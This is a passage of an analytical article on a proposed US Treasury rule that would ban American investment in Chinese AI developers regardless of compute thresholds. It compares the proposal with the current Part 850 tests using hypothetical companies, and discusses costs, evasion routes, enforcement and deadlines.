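The proposal would also cover more companies. According to Pillsbury, the COINS Act added companies "subject to the direction or control" of people or bodies tied to a country of concern. Rhodium Group reports that a company would meet this test under the proposal if a Chinese official body, company, citizen or permanent resident can direct its management through votes, contracts or other means. A company's "principal place of business" could be wherever it mainly operates, even if its formal headquarters are elsewhere.

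A hypothetical Singapore start-up trains a small model that recommends recipes. Its Chinese founder owns 30 per cent of the shares and controls its management by contract, and all its other shareholders are European. The start-up would not meet the ownership test in Part 850, which requires Chinese interests of at least 50 per cent, and the recipe model would not meet an AI test either. Under the proposal, the founder's contract could make the start-up a covered foreign person, and US investment in it would then be illegal because it develops the recipe model.

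### Why Treasury wants to drop the thresholds

Stan reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the proposal would keep adversaries from using American money to build technologies that endanger national security. That reason for restricting investment would apply equally well to a rule with thresholds. Rhodium Group interprets the change more specifically, as a response to AI advancing too fast for any single benchmark to identify the advanced models.

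DeepSeek-V3's lead over Llama 3.1 405B, a model trained with far more compute, is good evidence for that view, but it would also support less drastic changes. Treasury could lower the thresholds, combine compute with other measures, or use its existing power to update the numbers by public notice. Officials would have to keep revising the rule, and a threshold would be wrong for some time before each revision. Still, even if compute sorts models imperfectly near 10^25 operations, it can be used to distinguish a large language model from a small sales-forecasting program.

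Dropping the end-use tests fits Treasury's original account of the threat better than Part 850's reliance on the developer's intention does. In that account, the Chinese government can press private companies to hand over their technology, whatever they planned to do with it. The speed of progress doesn't explain dropping the tests, because a targeting system has a military purpose however its developer trained it. But Treasury's account applies to any useful software, so it doesn't by itself justify limiting the ban to AI.

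Treasury still uses tests of purpose for some technologies. Inside BCI's *US Treasury proposes barring new US private investment* (2026), an article from a trade publication on brain-computer interfaces, reports that the same proposal prohibits investment in quantum sensing only when the technology is meant for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use. Quantum sensors also have civilian uses, so Treasury evidently thinks investors can apply such a test to some dual-use products.

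The administration still uses measures of computation in its AI rules. Rhodium Group wrote on 30 October that it would be important to watch whether BIS also dropped compute measures from its AI export controls. Three weeks later, in a rule that Treasury had helped to write, BIS deleted the model-weight threshold but introduced its limit on rented computing power. That limit is compatible with Treasury's proposal because a data-centre operator can count its own chips far more easily than an investor can check a start-up's training run.

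### Three companies under both rules

A hypothetical firm in Wuhan trains a model on sales records and sells its forecasts to supermarkets. Training takes 10^22 operations, which ten chips could complete in about a month if each did 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The firm develops an AI system under Part 850, but the training is a tenth of the notification threshold and the system has no listed end use, so an American fund can invest without notifying Treasury. The proposal would prohibit the investment because it covers developers of any AI system.

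Even a very small investment might be banned. *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the rule would apply only to investments above $50,000. According to Inside BCI, that minimum exempts only notifiable deals. Since AI would have no notifiable tier, a $20,000 investment in the forecaster would be illegal under Inside BCI's account and lawful under the AP's. Inside BCI's account is more detailed and seems more likely to be right, but anyone relying on the difference should check the regulatory text.

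The fund could still buy the firm's forecasts or license its software, because doing so is generally not an investment. An American bank could also lend the firm money under the exception for bank lending.

The proposal would change little for a frontier laboratory in Beijing that has trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, because Part 850 already prohibits American investment in it. It would make more difference to a developer such as DeepSeek if its largest model still used about as many training operations as DeepSeek-V3, about 3.3 × 10^24. Americans can now invest in such a developer but must report it, and the proposal would ban the investment.

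An American fund that bought and reported a stake in such a laboratory in 2025 could keep it, since the new rule would not be retroactive. But the fund normally could not join the laboratory's next funding round. According to Inside BCI, the rule would exempt deals under binding, uncalled capital commitments made before the final rule takes effect. In such a commitment, an investor promises a sum in advance and pays it only when the fund asks for it.

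Americans may buy the laboratory's shares on a stock exchange, provided they gain no special rights such as a board seat. The exception makes sense if the main danger is the advice and contacts that private investors bring. But it favours large developers, which can attract buyers on a stock exchange, over small firms like the forecaster, which depend on private investors.

A company in Shenzhen makes a vacuum cleaner that answers spoken questions by sending them to an unaltered Alibaba model. Because the appliance runs partly on a model, it is an AI system under the current rule and would be an SI system under the proposal. Part 850 does not treat the company as the system's developer, because it neither designed nor substantively modified the underlying model. If the final rule keeps that principle, Americans can keep investing in the company. If it doesn't, connecting the model to the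 vacuum cleaner's microphone and motor could count as "integration design", and the ban would then apply.

If the manufacturer had trained its own small model to steer the vacuum cleaner around furniture, an investor would probably have to report the deal under Part 850, because the system controls a robot. Under Part 851 the investment would be illegal, even if the model were too small to do anything else. American investors might still be able to invest in a competitor that bought the same software from a supplier.

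### Certainty and evasion

Under the proposal, investors would not have to estimate a start-up's training compute, which is difficult. In many cases, they could tell from the company's website whether the ban applied. Developers could not remain eligible for American investment by stopping a training run at 9 × 10^24 operations, or by adding ordinary text to a biological dataset until biological data made up less than half of it.

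A flat ban would also prevent American investment in a start-up whose small, harmless model, such as the crop-yield estimator, later becomes a military tool. Neither of Part 850's tests can do that. But the ban would also stop investment in every crop-yield company that never works for an army, and there are presumably far more of those.

Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Wiseman and Tang that the proposal signals to markets that the US government is tracking where American capital goes. He argued that "capital can accelerate military-relevant capabilities just as surely as technology transfer can". This is a persuasive argument for screening outbound investment in companies whose work an army would want, but it doesn't establish that all AI developers are such companies.

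The proposal would also add the most certainty for specialised AI developers, but investors in these companies seldom doubted that some duty applied. Investors in ordinary companies that use some AI could often get a quick answer under Part 850, because those companies' models were so small. Under the proposal, they would have to find out who built each model and how much the company changed it.

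Companies would probably find new ways around the rule too. A Chinese group could train its models in one company that takes no American money and license them to a sister company that does. If the final rule does not cover users of third-party models, the sister company might not count as a developer. Treasury would then have to show that the two were really one business, or that the sister company had substantively modified the models.

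### Breadth, cost and the missing middle tier

Law firms differ on how large the change is. Wiley's *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026) calls the changes to the covered technologies and countries "modest" and stresses that the general framework stays the same. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) describes the AI provisions as significantly more restrictive than the current ones. WilmerHale's description is more accurate for AI. The types of deal and the basic duties are similar to those in the current rules, but investment in a company that trains a model at 10^22 operations would go from unrestricted to completely banned.

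Jason Chipman, a partner at WilmerHale, told the AP that the rule "will require more substantial compliance programs to manage risk". Investors who never meant to fund AI would bear some of the cost. For example, a fund buying into a Chinese logistics company would have to ask whether the company's route planner learns from data and who trained it. Treasury does not intend to publish a list of covered companies for now, so each investor would have to make its own checks, and two funds could reach different conclusions about the same company.

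The proposal would also affect Americans who work for foreign investors. A US citizen who is a partner at a London venture fund may not knowingly direct the fund into a deal that would be prohibited for an American. That partner can currently approve a purchase of shares in the Wuhan forecaster, but under Part 851 would have to stay out of the decision, although British colleagues could still approve the purchase.

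As that example also shows, the ban's effect is limited because European and Asian funds could replace much of the lost money, and some of the advice, unless their governments adopt similar rules. Rhodium Group expects Washington to press its trading partners to do so. The argument for acting alone is stronger where American investors offer something others cannot, such as contacts with leading AI companies, which a supermarket forecaster may not need.

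A complete ban would also deprive Treasury of much of the information it created the notification tier to collect. Law-abiding investors would have few AI deals to report, and officials would have to learn about small Chinese developers in other ways. Treasury has not said publicly how useful the AI reports were, so the loss is hard to measure.

The most serious objection is that the proposal does not distinguish ordinary AI from dangerous AI. Congress justified the Act by citing dual-use technologies that help foreign adversaries with military modernisation, surveillance and human rights abuses. A model that predicts umbrella sales has little to do with any of these. The thresholds in Part 850 are a poor way to separate such models from large general-purpose ones, but the proposal would treat investment in the developer of a sales-forecasting model the same as investment in the maker of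 a missile-guidance system.

Treasury would have to choose which violations to pursue. Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) reported that Congress had authorised up to $150 million for the programme, but that the current budget request was for less than $10 million and seven new civilian staff. An office of that size can't investigate every American stake in a Chinese firm with a forecasting model. It would presumably concentrate on military and advanced general-purpose systems, so something like the old distinctions could return through enforcement decisions. Because those distinctions would not appear in the regulation, a cautious fund would avoid harmless deals that Treasury never meant to pursue.

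The COINS Act requires Treasury to create a procedure for issuing advisory opinions on the regulations at industry's request. These opinions could help, though Skadden expects the procedure to be narrow. The president can also waive the rules for activities in the national interest, but an investor in a small forecasting firm is unlikely to receive a waiver.

Treasury could address many of these objections without restoring a prohibition threshold. It could ban investment in companies that sell AI systems, exempt models that a company builds only for its own civilian business, and require notification for the rest. Some disputes about what counts as internal use would remain, but Treasury would still receive the information in notifications, and investors would avoid most arguments about how to count computing operations.

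### Which rule applies now

The proposed text is not binding, so the compute thresholds and end-use tests in Part 850 still apply. On 5 December 2026, an American may invest in the Wuhan forecaster without filing anything. An investment in a Chinese company with a model trained using 10^24 operations requires a report, unless an end-use test or a government list makes the investment illegal.

Comments on the proposal close on 7 December, and Treasury will make them public. The COINS Act gave Treasury 450 days to issue final regulations, so they are due by 13 March 2027, 96 days after the comment period ends. Treasury may change any part of the proposal before then, including the AI ban. Ryan Majerus, a former US trade official now at the law firm King & Spalding, told Wiseman and Tang that the proposal was "just the first step in a fairly long process".

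A final rule may not take effect on the day Treasury issues it. Treasury issued Part 850 in late October 2024, and it took effect on 2 January 2025. According to Steptoe, Part 850 stays in force until Treasury completes the new regulations, so it should continue to apply if Treasury misses the March deadline.

The proposal adds dates to Part 850 so that it, including its old thresholds, would continue to govern conduct from the period when it applied. If an American buys a stake in January 2027 in a Chinese company whose model took 10^24 operations to train, and fails to report the purchase, Treasury could still penalise the investor under the 10^23 threshold after Part 851 has replaced Part 850.
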